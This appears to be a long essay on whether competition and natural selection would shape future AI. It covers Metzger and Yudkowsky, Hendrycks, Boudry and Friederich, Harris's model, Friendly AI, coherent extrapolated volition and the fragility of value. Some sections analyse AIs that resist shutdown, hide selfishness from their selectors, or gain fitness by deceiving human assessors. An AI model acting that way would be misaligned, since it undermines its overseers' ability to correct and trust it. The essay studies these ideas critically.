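A few days later, on the same mailing list, Perry Metzger said that trying to get rid of Darwinian evolution was "like trying to get rid of gravitation". He wrote that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that much more was necessary and listed other conditions, which Metzger (2004) went through point by point.

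| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's reply |
|---|---|
| Frequent death, to free up limited resources | Many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve; and the unprepared will keep dying when they meet the prepared |
| Competing types with heritable characteristics | Any change at all creates these |
| Substantial variation in those characteristics | A little is enough to start with, and more will arise |
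| Substantial variation in reproductive success | Slight advantages add up: the "compound interest effect" |
| Correlation between heritable characteristics and success | Matters less when entities design their descendants |
| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in about six to twelve |

Metzger's replies vary in quality. Single-celled organisms may not age, but they starve and other organisms eat them, so they do free up resources. His answer about correlation looks mistaken. If no heritable characteristic affects success, success can't make any characteristic more common, whoever does the designing. His argument about small advantages was much stronger.

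Yudkowsky also said that selection depends on variation and uses it up. Metzger answered that he saw billions of species in the real world. Both can be right. Without mutation, a population's average reproductive success rises each generation in proportion to the variance in success, so the rise stops once the best type has replaced the others. But living things keep producing new mutations and live in many different environments. The two men disagreed about whether machines would do the same.

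Metzger asked why Yudkowsky had such an "astounding vitriolic reaction" to the idea that evolution might continue. But someone can hate an outcome and still be right that it is avoidable, just as someone can calmly accept it and be wrong. Metzger's own case was an appeal to something like a law of nature, and he didn't argue that the winners would deserve to win. (Later that year Nick Bostrom sent the list an essay on how evolution could lead to a dystopia.)

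### How much selection?

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2007 in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, where he quoted Metzger's claim and said it left out the important question, "How much selection pressure?" The usual short definitions of natural selection don't help answer that. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes their core as variation, heredity and differences in fitness, all of which come in degrees.

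Yudkowsky used the Price equation. In its simplest form, it says that the change in the average of some characteristic equals the covariance between that characteristic and relative reproductive success. Covariance measures how far two things vary together, so it is zero when either of them doesn't vary. A closely related formula from animal breeding makes the arithmetic easier:

*R* = *h*²*S*.

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the average trait value of the individuals that reproduce and that of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in the population's average.

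Suppose a population of AI agents averages 100 on some measure of how aggressively they acquire resources, and the agents that get copied average 110. The selection differential, *S*, is then 10. If the heritability, *h*², is 0.5, the next generation averages 105. If *S* and *h*² stay the same, the population reaches 200 after 20 generations. But if all the agents are exact copies with a score of 100, the ones that leave descendants also average 100, so *S* is 0 and the average stays at 100 no matter how strongly the agents compete.

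Yudkowsky thought that carefully designed machines could be close to that second case. The makers of a self-copying nanomachine could encrypt its instructions so that a single wrong digit scrambled the whole set. A damaged machine would then fail instead of becoming a slightly different machine, much like Leitl's brittle clone. A comment in *Intelligence or evolution*, a later forum discussion, argues that preventing mutation would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. If error correction that prevented every future mutation took 0.001 per cent of its storage, it would lose no more than that to mutation.

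Corporations fail Yudkowsky's test for a different reason. They compete, and bad ones go bankrupt, but a spin-off may have little in common with its parent's parent. Selection can't build up changes over many generations if inherited traits are lost after four. DNA is copied with only about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage has time to spread over 768 generations, and another gene can then build on it.

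The argument from exact copying has two limits. First, error correction prevents accidental changes, but a machine can still change its own design on purpose, and one with the goal of becoming more capable will do so constantly. It would have to be sure that each improvement left its goals unchanged. Second, exact copying stops a population from changing only if all its members are identical to begin with. If half the agents score 90, half score 110 and all of them copy perfectly, heritability is complete and selection between the two types works at full strength.

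Metzger's compound interest shows how strong that can be. Take two lineages of equal size that copy themselves perfectly, one growing at 2 per cent per period and the other at 1 per cent. After 1,000 periods the ratio between them is

(1.02 / 1.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 19,000.

The slower lineage has grown to about 21,000 times its original size, but its share of the population has fallen from half to about one part in 19,000. This requires no mutation, and neither lineage has to become more complex.

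A reader made a similar point in a comment on the 2007 post, in which Yudkowsky had set out what evolution needs to build complex adaptations. The reader argued that a simple change can be disastrous too. If one nanomachine loses the circuit that stops it from copying itself, a single step of selection is enough to cause a disaster. Likewise, space colonists who strip every star of its resources as fast as they can may be very rare at the start and still end up dominating the frontier.

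The supply of matter limits compound growth, though. In 1,000 periods the faster lineage would grow about 400-million-fold. If there is only enough matter for the two together to grow a hundredfold, they run out after about 264 periods, when the faster one is only 13 or 14 times as large as the other. After that, the outcome depends on whether lineages can take resources from each other. If nobody dies and property is secure, the slower lineage can keep its 7 per cent indefinitely. Yudkowsky's condition about frequent death therefore matters a great deal at this point. Metzger assumed that the strong would go on destroying the weak.

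### Breeding or natural selection?

Hendrycks's 2023 argument updates Metzger's position. Its premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He expects many AIs rather than one, partly because groups of varied systems tend to make better decisions than a single system and because users will want AIs specialised for different tasks. He also thinks the number of generations matters more than the number of years. He suggests that if AIs design their own successors, millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

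An AI can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense without intending to be, just as a lion can kill another male's cubs without thinking about its genes. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so deeply built into a company's operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The company will probably keep the second one longer, even if nobody wanted an AI that resists shutdown.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks shifts from one meaning of natural selection to another. He relies on Lewontin's three conditions, and dog breeding meets all of them. Yet breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by not letting aggressive ones breed. The selfishness that Hendrycks finds in nature comes from *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent decides who reproduces. People still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and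 release, so Boudry and Friederich call these systems domesticated. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes the same case for general readers.

They accept that domesticated AIs could be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision, would be a grave danger. But they argue that competition between companies is different. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security, and the settlements helped to bankrupt it.

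The comparison with airlines works because plane crashes are obvious, whereas Hendrycks's AI that is awkward to switch off may look like a reliable product for years. Boudry and Friederich discuss how opaque modern AI is, and point out that breeders of plants and animals worked for centuries without understanding genetics. But those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, even though potatoes don't try to deceive anyone. Boudry and Friederich respond to the worry that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it by arguing that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the worry assumes what it sets out to prove. This is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but a small amount could arise by accident in training, and selection would then favour the systems that hid it best.

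They also suggest that natural selection may end altogether, since they see no reason for superintelligent AIs to submit to such a bumbling process when they could be "masters of their own fate". Yudkowsky had said something similar about millions of intelligent mutations. But an AI can decide what its own descendants will be like without being able to decide how many descendants its rivals have. Even if both lineages in the example had planned their growth rates with perfect foresight, the faster would still outnumber the slower by 19,000 to 1. To prevent that, the planners would have to agree among themselves, or one of them would have to be in charge.

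### A model of self-designing AI

In April 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published a mathematical treatment of the case that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over, in which AIs design their own successors. Random mutation plays no part in the model. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from an endless branching tree of possible programs. Each program *m* proposes a successor *n* with some probability *Q*ₙₘ, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. Each program also has a fitness, *f*, which is the amount of computing power that humans give to its descendants. People control the fitness, but they don't control which successors a program designs. From one generation to the next, the population changes by the rule

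**y**(*t* + 1) = **QF** **y**(*t*),

where **y** lists how much there is of each program and **F** holds the fitnesses. In words, multiply each program's quantity by its fitness, then divide the result among the successors it designs.

A program's long-run success depends on its "lineage exponent", the long-run average factor by which all its descendants together multiply per generation. Its own fitness is a poor guide to that success. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but its successors all have a fitness of 1.1, while another has a fitness of 1 and its successors all have a fitness of 1.2. The first starts with three times as many descendants, but the second overtakes it within 13 further generations. Harris proves that if one group's exponent is higher than that of everything else, the group's share of the population approaches 100 per cent. The lineages growing at 2 and 1 per cent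 are a simple case, with exponents of 1.02 and 1.01.

Harris also proves that fitness need not rise. Each program could design a slightly worse successor, until fitness falls to zero. To rule this out, he assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies. He calls the second assumption η-locking. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges on the highest level that any program can reach. This happens because locked copies of a fit program preserve its fitness and keep multiplying at the same rate. Unlocked programs may do better or worse, but they keep producing locked copies, and the fittest locked lines eventually crowd out everything else.

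This result is odd for anyone who hopes that competition will bring endless growth. Locked programs take over the whole population, so the contest ends with almost every program copying itself unchanged. If fitness has no upper limit, average fitness keeps reaching new highs, but useless programs can still make up a large part of the population. Yudkowsky saw exact copying as a way to stop evolution, but here it makes selection reliable, because other programs still supply new designs.

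Harris then applies the model to deception. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its usefulness and its ability to fool the people who assess it. Programs pass on the two traits independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing useful successors. Under the same assumptions as before, both traits rise to their maximum. If usefulness can add up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 3, the population's fitness ends up at 13, and honest programs, whose fitness is at most 10, disappear. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat the tests, but there would be no special reward for fooling people.

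That counts against the more reassuring half of Boudry and Friederich's argument. Humans hand out all the computing power in Harris's model, so every program in it is domesticated, yet deception still spreads. But it spreads because Harris assumed that deception increases a program's fitness. If assessors usually catch and delete deceptive programs, deception lowers fitness instead, and selection removes the trait, as it removed the dogs that bit their owners.

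Harris says his model also leaves out a good deal. Its AIs don't communicate, form alliances or react to each other, and they can't merge their code. Boudry and Friederich had stressed that companies constantly borrow from one another, which makes lines of descent hard to separate. Alliances could matter even more, because machines that can make binding agreements might agree to limit how fast any of them grows. They would then be controlling selection from within, and would need a way to deal with any machine that broke the agreement.

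## Why did Yudkowsky come to argue for preserving human values?

Machines that agreed to limit their own growth would need something worth limiting it for. Eliezer Yudkowsky eventually answered that this was human values, or whatever those values would develop into. As a teenager he had believed almost the opposite, that nobody needed to give a superintelligence any values because it would find the right ones by itself.

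### The interim meaning of life

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list about an essay he had just put online, "Staring into the Singularity" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of minds so much smarter than ours that we can't foresee what follows. The essay offered an "Interim Meaning of Life" until someone found the real one: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

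Tim Freeman objected that people should maximize their chance of reaching the singularity rather than hurry, since nobody knew how to build a stable society of enhanced humans. Yudkowsky replied, in an exchange he posted as *Interim purpose* (1996), that the quickest route was also the most likely to succeed, because if the singularity didn't happen by 2035 it wouldn't happen at all. He said he was surer that the resulting minds, which he called Powers, would behave ethically than that the sun would come up the next day. He thought they would kill people for their atoms, without making backups, only if human survival threatened them and human life had no meaning.

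Yudkowsky gave his reasons on the list in December. Most goals serve other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue to stop an itch. He thought that anyone who keeps asking what justifies a goal ends up with goals that came from upbringing or evolution, and that evolution's goals were "simply manufactured without any justification whatsoever". The real Meaning of Life would be a goal that justified itself, without "being urged on us by evolution", as he put it two days later. A Power would question all its goals and so would look for this one. He warned against giving it anything like Laws of Robotics, because they might backfire. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, ethically speaking he didn't care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

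Yudkowsky's view differed from the competitive-growth view. He trusted intelligence to discover moral truth, did not make competition the goal, and gave evolution's purposes no authority. He did share Moravec's readiness to see humans replaced. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". But he expected the successors to improve because smarter minds are better at designing smarter minds, a process that doesn't require rivals. He also hoped that people might live to see the "ultimate ends of existence", so he valued the successors largely for what they would find out.

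### The argument from zero

Years later, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed the argument behind all this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, attributing it to "Eliezer1997". He warned that he didn't trust his memory and found his old writings too painful to reread, but he remembered the argument well. Yudkowsky (1998) had set out almost the same one on the Extropians list when a member named Alejandro Dubrovsky asked why he wanted the singularity.

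The 1998 version starts with no goals at all. Either every goal has zero value or at least one goal has some. Call the probability that something has value *p*, and let *V*(*a*) be the value of an action *a* if something does. The expected value of the action is then

*p* × *V*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0,

and the difference between two actions *a* and *b* is *p* × [*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)]. As long as *p* is above zero, it can't change which action is better. So we may act as if life certainly has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is. Yudkowsky then added two claims about the world: a superintelligence is the best way to find out what has value, and once it knows, it will act accordingly. It follows that we should build one.

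In the 2008 version he added a reply to anyone who feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either this would be right or nothing is right, and that in both cases there would be no grounds to object.

The algebra is correct. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that it also works if every outcome is worth 100 instead of zero, since equal amounts on both sides cancel. He took this as a sign that he had been thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, when it is a way of describing preferences between them.

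The argument fails because it leaves out the possibility that things matter because people care about them, even if the universe has no purpose of its own. In that case, a superintelligence that didn't care about the same things could destroy everything of value, so this possibility doesn't cancel out. Dubrovsky saw the omission straight away and replied that moral questions might have several answers, depending on the observer, and that a person could still be in the wrong by one of them.

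Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a moral truth exists which any superintelligence would find and obey, in which case building one scores +100. There is a 50 per cent chance that nothing matters, which scores zero, and a 30 per cent chance that value depends on human concerns, in which case building an indifferent superintelligence scores −100. The expected score is 20 − 30, or −10. If we drop the case in which nothing matters and rescale the other two, it becomes −20. The cancelling step still works, but building the machine is now the worse choice.

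Yudkowsky had also assumed that any mind which worked out what it *should* do would feel bound to do it. In 2008 he said he had treated "should" as a pure essence of compellingness without noticing that this was an assumption. A contributor to a later discussion, *Real meaning of life has been found*, asked why a machine would be motivated by discovering that it could reach a higher score with some other goal, since it doesn't have that goal. And a machine with no goals, as in the first step of the argument, would have no reason to do the calculation.

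In February 1997, Yudkowsky tied morality to two other mysteries, why anything exists and conscious experience. He thought that creating an objective, self-justifying goal would require solving both, and put the chance of success at 20 to 70 per cent, depending on how optimistic he felt that day. By 2008 he thought the whole approach was wrong, because nobody can make a safe plan around something that confuses them. "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding," he wrote.

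### How much came from the Extropians?

Yudkowsky credited his interest in the singularity to a different source, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a September 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he described borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library. When he read Vinge's sentence about a point beyond which the world passes our understanding, he thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He published "Staring into the Singularity" a few months later. He also credited Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* with starting him on the ideas that replaced his early view.

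Yudkowsky found readers and critics on the Extropians list, but he didn't get his belief in an objective morality there, at least not as a shared doctrine. Another member, John K. Clark, disputed it. Yudkowsky had admitted that he had nothing to point to, and Clark (1997), in *The Meaning of Life*, took this to show that "ethics are what we say they are". Clark also called ethics the most important human invention. Yudkowsky replied a few days later that he identified with reason, and that he was free if he acted according to it.

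In 2008, Yudkowsky blamed his mistake on having attacked other people's positions much harder than his own, not on his liking for intelligence or his love of technology. The Extropians' enthusiasm for intelligence and self-transformation probably encouraged him, but that is an inference from the similarity between their views and his at the time.

### Friendly AI

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he had made his "huge philosophical blunder" at sixteen and did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He was twenty from September 1999 to September 2000, so this was around the time he was promoting the Sysop. He recalled that he first asked what would happen if the programmers got an AI's goals wrong on the first try. An AI pursuing a goal will normally resist attempts to change that goal, so its makers would have to design it from the start to accept corrections.

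The nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for AI systems that make plans in the real world and act in ways that benefit humans and don't harm them. The design had to keep working as the AI became far more intelligent than its makers, which ruled out any safeguard that depended on keeping it stupid or feeding it false beliefs. Goertzel, despite his quarrels with the Extropians, called the work the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

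Yudkowsky no longer expected friendliness to appear by itself. In one of his examples, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Everyone who hears the story recognizes this as unfriendly, but only because of complicated mental machinery that an AI won't have unless someone provides it.

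He also didn't want to write down a list of correct actions. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller should adopt the goal of fewer accidents and find out which side is safer, whatever its programmers thought. He went further and said that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He kept some of his old faith in superintelligence, since he still expected the AI to do moral philosophy better than we can, but he now wanted it to start from human purposes.

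Yudkowsky had also begun to ask what a good future would be like for the people living in it. In his January 2002 essay *Singularity Fun Theory*, he tried to show that someone with infinite time could have an infinite amount of fun, without each further bit requiring exponentially more computing power. On this view, minds might have to keep growing, but growth would be valuable to them as a way to avoid running out of interesting things to do.

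### Coherent extrapolated volition

In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a Friendly AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It should do so only where those wishes agree.

In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in there, but it is in box B. Fred has *decided* on box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his *volition* is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. If a Fred with less hatred would look back in horror, then killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

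Yudkowsky described three ways that working out a volition can go badly. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when small accidents would lead Fred to want quite different things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. Yudkowsky thought the AI should be more willing to heed a distant objection than to act on a distant wish. If our distant future selves prized cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

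Agreement depended on how strong and clear a preference was, as well as how many people held it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Within two days, though, Yudkowsky had decided that rules like these shouldn't be fixed in the AI at the start, because they might make it too hard to adopt better ones. He wanted coherent extrapolated volition to be an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what humanity would want to replace it with. If humanity wouldn't want such an AI, the program should shut itself down.

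Yudkowsky's proposal left room for the morals of 2004 to change. He pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and he expected that something about a good future would horrify us too. He wanted to preserve the human capacity to argue, reflect and feel ashamed of past mistakes, which he thought had produced moral progress so far. Evolution without a target could easily lose this capacity. The same paper's list of easy ways to wipe out the human species includes self-modification that doesn't preserve its goal, with directed evolution as an example.

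He also wanted to give programmers no special vote. He asked what advice al-Qaeda terrorists would want an atheist American to follow if the American were writing a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future. They would tell him to work out what he would think if he knew more, and to include the rest of the world, rather than trust his present opinions. By the same reasoning, the American should give them that advice too. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to people who believe in a moral theory. If an argument for the theory would persuade any open-minded person, extrapolation should find that argument, though he doubted that any such theory exists.

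The procedure relies heavily on separating what people believe from what they want. This is easy with Fred's diamond, but Phil Goetz, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky's on LessWrong, doubted that it could be done in general. In *Ethics is not geometry* he considered a moth that steers by keeping a constant angle to the moon and so ends up circling a lamp. The moth might believe that the lamp is the moon, prefer to fly that way, or just have a reflex. If much of human morality is like this, telling people more facts may not reveal what they "really" want, because there may be no settled fact about it. Yudkowsky's answer was that if a volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, which would avoid a disaster but leave the machine without a goal.

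### A thousand shards of desire

By 2007 Yudkowsky was also arguing that human values are too complicated to replace with a simple rule. He started with their origin, asking in *Thou Art Godshatter* why evolution, which selects genes only by how well they replicate, produced creatures who invented condoms.

Evolution couldn't produce animals whose only desire was to leave as many descendants as possible, because for hundreds of millions of years animals had no way to reason about reproduction. A squirrel can't foresee that fat stored in autumn will help it to mate in spring. Evolution instead gave animals rewards for things that had usually led to offspring, such as sweet food, sex, safe nests and strong alliances. When human ancestors became clever enough to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. As a result, although evolution selected only for reproduction, people care about many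 things for their own sake, including music, friendship and their children.

This matters for the competitive-growth view because a person can agree that competition to reproduce produced human love without wanting to make reproduction the purpose of life. Love arose partly because natural selection was such a crude process. Yudkowsky thought that another billion years of it might well produce creatures who cared only about having descendants.

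Writers discussing the complexity of human value often borrow the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, friendship, justice, power, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, security, adventure, novelty and a good reputation. The list has achievement and novelty on it, but not growth as such.

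The claim that value is complex is about how short a description can be. We can describe a million alternating zeros and ones in a few words, but a record of a million coin tosses has no summary that lets someone reconstruct it. Yudkowsky thought human values were closer to the coin tosses. In 2004 he had imagined writing them as a sum,

*U*(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + *U*₃(*x*) + …,

with hundreds of terms, though he added that human psychology doesn't really work like that. If programmers gave an AI good copies of the first ten, he asked, what would happen to *U*₁₁ through *U*₂₄₅? An AI might keep people safe by taking away their liberty, as the robots do in the story *With Folded Hands*.

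One reader objected to this by comparing human values to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. The part of Deep Blue that scored positions had about 8,000 components. Someone who lost them all could build an equally good replacement knowing only that the aim was to win at chess. The reader suggested that our thousand desires might also be components that serve a simpler aim. Another reader answered that if Deep Blue *enjoyed* using its 8,000 components, it wouldn't care what its programmers had built them for. I think that answer is right, because we can treat love as a replaceable device for spreading genes only if we already accept that spreading genes is the point.

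### Losing only one

In January 2009 Yudkowsky added that value is fragile, arguing that leaving out even one important part could make the future worthless. He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time. Another mind wants all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels the joy of discovery and love without discovering anything or finding anyone to love. A third mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. This third case is close to I. J. Good's civilisation of unconscious machines. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether such a mind was possible.

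An intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily get bored, because it can need to explore without wanting novelty for its own sake. Imagine someone who will eat a thousand dinners in a town with ten restaurants and wants only the best food. She tries each restaurant a few times, then goes to the best one for the other 950 or so dinners. Real people want to try somewhere else even when they know the food will be worse, but Yudkowsky thought most possible superintelligences would treat the universe the way this diner treats the restaurants.

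Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. This qualification is necessary because if human values were a simple sum of 245 equally important parts, losing one would remove less than half a per cent of the total. Losing a part is catastrophic only if it affects how much the others are worth. Variety may have this effect. If repeating an experience adds nothing, a billion copies of the best experience are worth no more than one. But if each repetition counts in full, they are worth a billion times as much, and a future without boredom might be excellent. At least one reader said that the endless repetition didn't seem worthless to them. Whether value is fragile depends partly on disputed questions about value itself, and Yudkowsky's examples appeal to people who already share his answers.

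Other readers worried that the argument also applies to differences between people's values. If a small difference can ruin everything, then a future that perfectly follows one person's values might be dreadful by another's. One commenter said that an average of all human moralities could still produce something horrifying, even if it was better than a galaxy of paperclips. (The paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal.) Yudkowsky could say that people would agree more after reflection, but he had no proof of this.

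Yudkowsky insisted that he would be happy with a strange future, even a galaxy of creatures who looked nothing like us and traded goods we couldn't imagine. But he argued that a liking for strangeness and variety is itself a human value, and that if nobody in the future has it, nobody will try to restore it.

### Could competition keep what we value?

Robin Hanson commented on the post that he had read all of Yudkowsky's arguments and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that it had, judged by human values, and that we have nothing else to judge it by. His reply is consistent, but a paperclip maximiser could say the same about whatever produced it.

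A later commenter made a much more detailed case for competition. Yudkowsky had shown that a mind without rivals could lose its capacity for boredom, the commenter said, but not that a mind that never got bored could keep up with rivals that did. The commenter looked for evidence in minds that evolved. Spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem able to live very monotonous lives, whereas parrots, dogs, cats and humans suffer from monotony. The first group mostly have small brains, short lives, many offspring and a narrow range of habitats, and can rely on natural selection to adapt them. Animals that live longer and face changing conditions have to learn, and boredom pushes them to do it. The commenter argued that intelligent minds are now changing the world quickly, so if competition continues, only minds that keep learning will remain powerful, and a world of paperclip makers that never got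 bored would not last.

The commenter then put the conclusion as a comparison of proportions. Let *X* be the set of possible minds that could evolve in competition with others and come to dominate humanity. Let *Y* be the set of value systems that might result if programmers tried to list humanity's final values and fixed them in a single logical machine. Let *f* count the members of a set that we would not find repugnant. The claim is that

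*f*(*X*) / |*X*| ≫ *f*(*Y*) / |*Y*|.

In other words, a much larger share of the competitors than of the fixed value systems would be acceptable to us. If the shares were one in a hundred and one in a million, we would be far better off choosing competition. The commenter recommended studying the conditions that give rise to intelligence, consciousness, curiosity and affection, and then trying to maintain those conditions in the future.

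This is a good argument against writing down human values once and never revising them. It also avoids having to specify curiosity or affection exactly, which nobody knows how to do. But it doesn't support competition as an end, since *f* counts what *we* find acceptable. The commenter wants roughly what Yudkowsky wants and thinks competition is a more reliable way to get it.

As a prediction, it has weaknesses. Nobody knows either proportion, and *Y* doesn't describe coherent extrapolated volition, which was meant to avoid this kind of fixed list. The evidence comes from animals that all share an ancestor, as the commenter acknowledged. The commenter also said that intelligence never disappears from a line of animals once it has evolved, but this is wrong if simple nervous systems count, as they seem to here. Myxozoans, tiny parasites related to jellyfish, have lost their nerve cells. Someone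 would also have to keep the future within the right conditions while the competitors tried to get out of them, which would take much of the steering that competition was supposed to make unnecessary.

Yudkowsky partly conceded the point about evolved minds. He thought an evolved alien species was very likely to have something like pleasure and pain, and had a medium chance of wanting a steady supply of novelty. He gave a paperclip maximiser that came from badly designed or self-improving code a medium chance of the first trait and a low chance of the second. He expected neither the aliens nor the maximiser to have a sense of humour.

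In a comment on the same post, Wei Dai sorted human values by the conditions likely to produce them. He thought that many could survive naturally if no single AI took over. Which values would survive competition may depend on whether those conditions would still hold for competing minds that run as software.

| Condition | Dai's examples | Would it hold for software minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Being intelligent | power, resources | Yes |
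| Roughly human-level brain power | boredom, knowledge | Only at first |
| Evolutionary competition | reproduction, survival, family | Yes, though family may mean copies |
| Being unable to copy one's mind | individual identity, fear of death | No |
| Being unable to trigger one's own rewards directly | pain, pleasure | Probably not |
| Sexual reproduction | beauty, status, sex | No |
| Sexual reproduction and intelligence | music, art, literature, humour | No |
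| Being unable to prove one's beliefs directly | honesty, reputation, piety | Perhaps not |

Of the values on this list, competition seems most likely to preserve the desires for power, resources and survival. Most people trying to stay alive would give those up last, but they wouldn't call them the best things in life. Software minds might keep some of the other values out of habit or affection, but then they would be preserving values deliberately.

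### Evolution as the source of all value

Tim Tyler, another regular commenter, thought the contrast between evolution and human values was mistaken. He argued that evolution produced the value that exists now and will produce the value that exists in future, and that we are part of this process rather than an alternative to it. On this view, passing on our ideals or designing a kinder machine is part of evolution. Beren Millidge made a similar argument in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025). He said that human values are not arbitrary, because they came from Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they press against the limits of their resources, and that the same kind of competition created all the complexity of life.

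Both are right that human values arose through a natural process. That process may produce love and curiosity again, but it also produced parasites that eat their hosts alive. If "evolution" covers everything that people and machines will ever do, including building a singleton to stop competition, Tyler's claim is true of every future and can't help us choose between them. If it means natural selection among rivals, the claim is a forecast, and the argument about godshatter gives a reason to doubt it. Selection gave us values beyond reproduction because it acted on animals that couldn't plan, so it might not give such values to minds that can.

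### Goertzel's case for growth

Ben Goertzel proposed another alternative in 2004. He had accused the Extropians of neglecting compassion, but he also thought that growth, roughly the creation of new patterns, was a basic value. He proposed that an AI should promote happiness, growth and choice together, and called this "Voluntary Joyous Growth". He argued mainly on practical grounds that an AI that keeps redesigning itself may struggle to keep a goal as specific as kindness to humans. A broad principle that makes sense to many kinds of mind would be more likely to survive, and it would give the AI a reason to value humans as beings who can be happy, grow and choose.

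In a paper of the same year, Yudkowsky argued against all proposals of this form, which he mocked as "Four Great Moral Principles". He objected that an AI devoted to such principles would have no reason to let anyone change them if they turned out to be wrong. Short principles also rely on the listener having human feelings. A person told to promote joyous growth will know that this doesn't mean filling the solar system with tiny, ecstatic, constantly changing machines. An AI might not know this, or might know and not care. If people would choose joyous growth on reflection, coherent extrapolated volition should arrive at it anyway.

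Goertzel could fairly answer that Yudkowsky hadn't specified his goal either. The 2004 paper describes the central step, in which the AI turns knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition, as "something complicated". In 2010 Goertzel also rejected the claim that human value is fragile, writing that it had taken many forms and changed a great deal over time, and that he thought it was fairly robust. History supports him, but all those changes took place among people with much the same basic drives, including a tendency to get bored.

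Yudkowsky and Goertzel were closer on growth than their arguments suggest. Yudkowsky wanted minds to keep learning and finding new kinds of fun. Goertzel valued joy and choice as well as growth, so he could object to an expanding civilisation in which nobody was happy or free. His principle also doesn't require anyone to compete.

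## What could unrestrained competition destroy?

Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued that ordinary competition could produce an expanding civilisation in which nobody is happy, even without a tyrant or a badly programmed machine. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which evolution might keep making more complex and intelligent things while gradually eliminating everything people care about. Bostrom didn't claim that either would happen, only that we have no strong reason to assume they won't.

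Bostrom set aside sudden disasters, such as nuclear war, and futures in which life becomes simpler. Growth and complexity continue in both of his scenarios, which makes the scenarios a fairly direct test of the competitive-growth view.

### The Panglossian view

Doctor Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide*, insists that all is for the best. Bostrom borrowed the name for the view that evolution's record gives us good reason to trust it. Life began without consciousness and went on to produce minds, language and reason. More recently, culture and technology have given billions of people longer and richer lives.

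Bostrom's first objection is that much of this may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligence evolves. All intelligent observers would live on the other 0.1 per cent and look back on an unbroken run of success. They would see the same record if life almost always led to intelligence, so the record isn't evidence that it does. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

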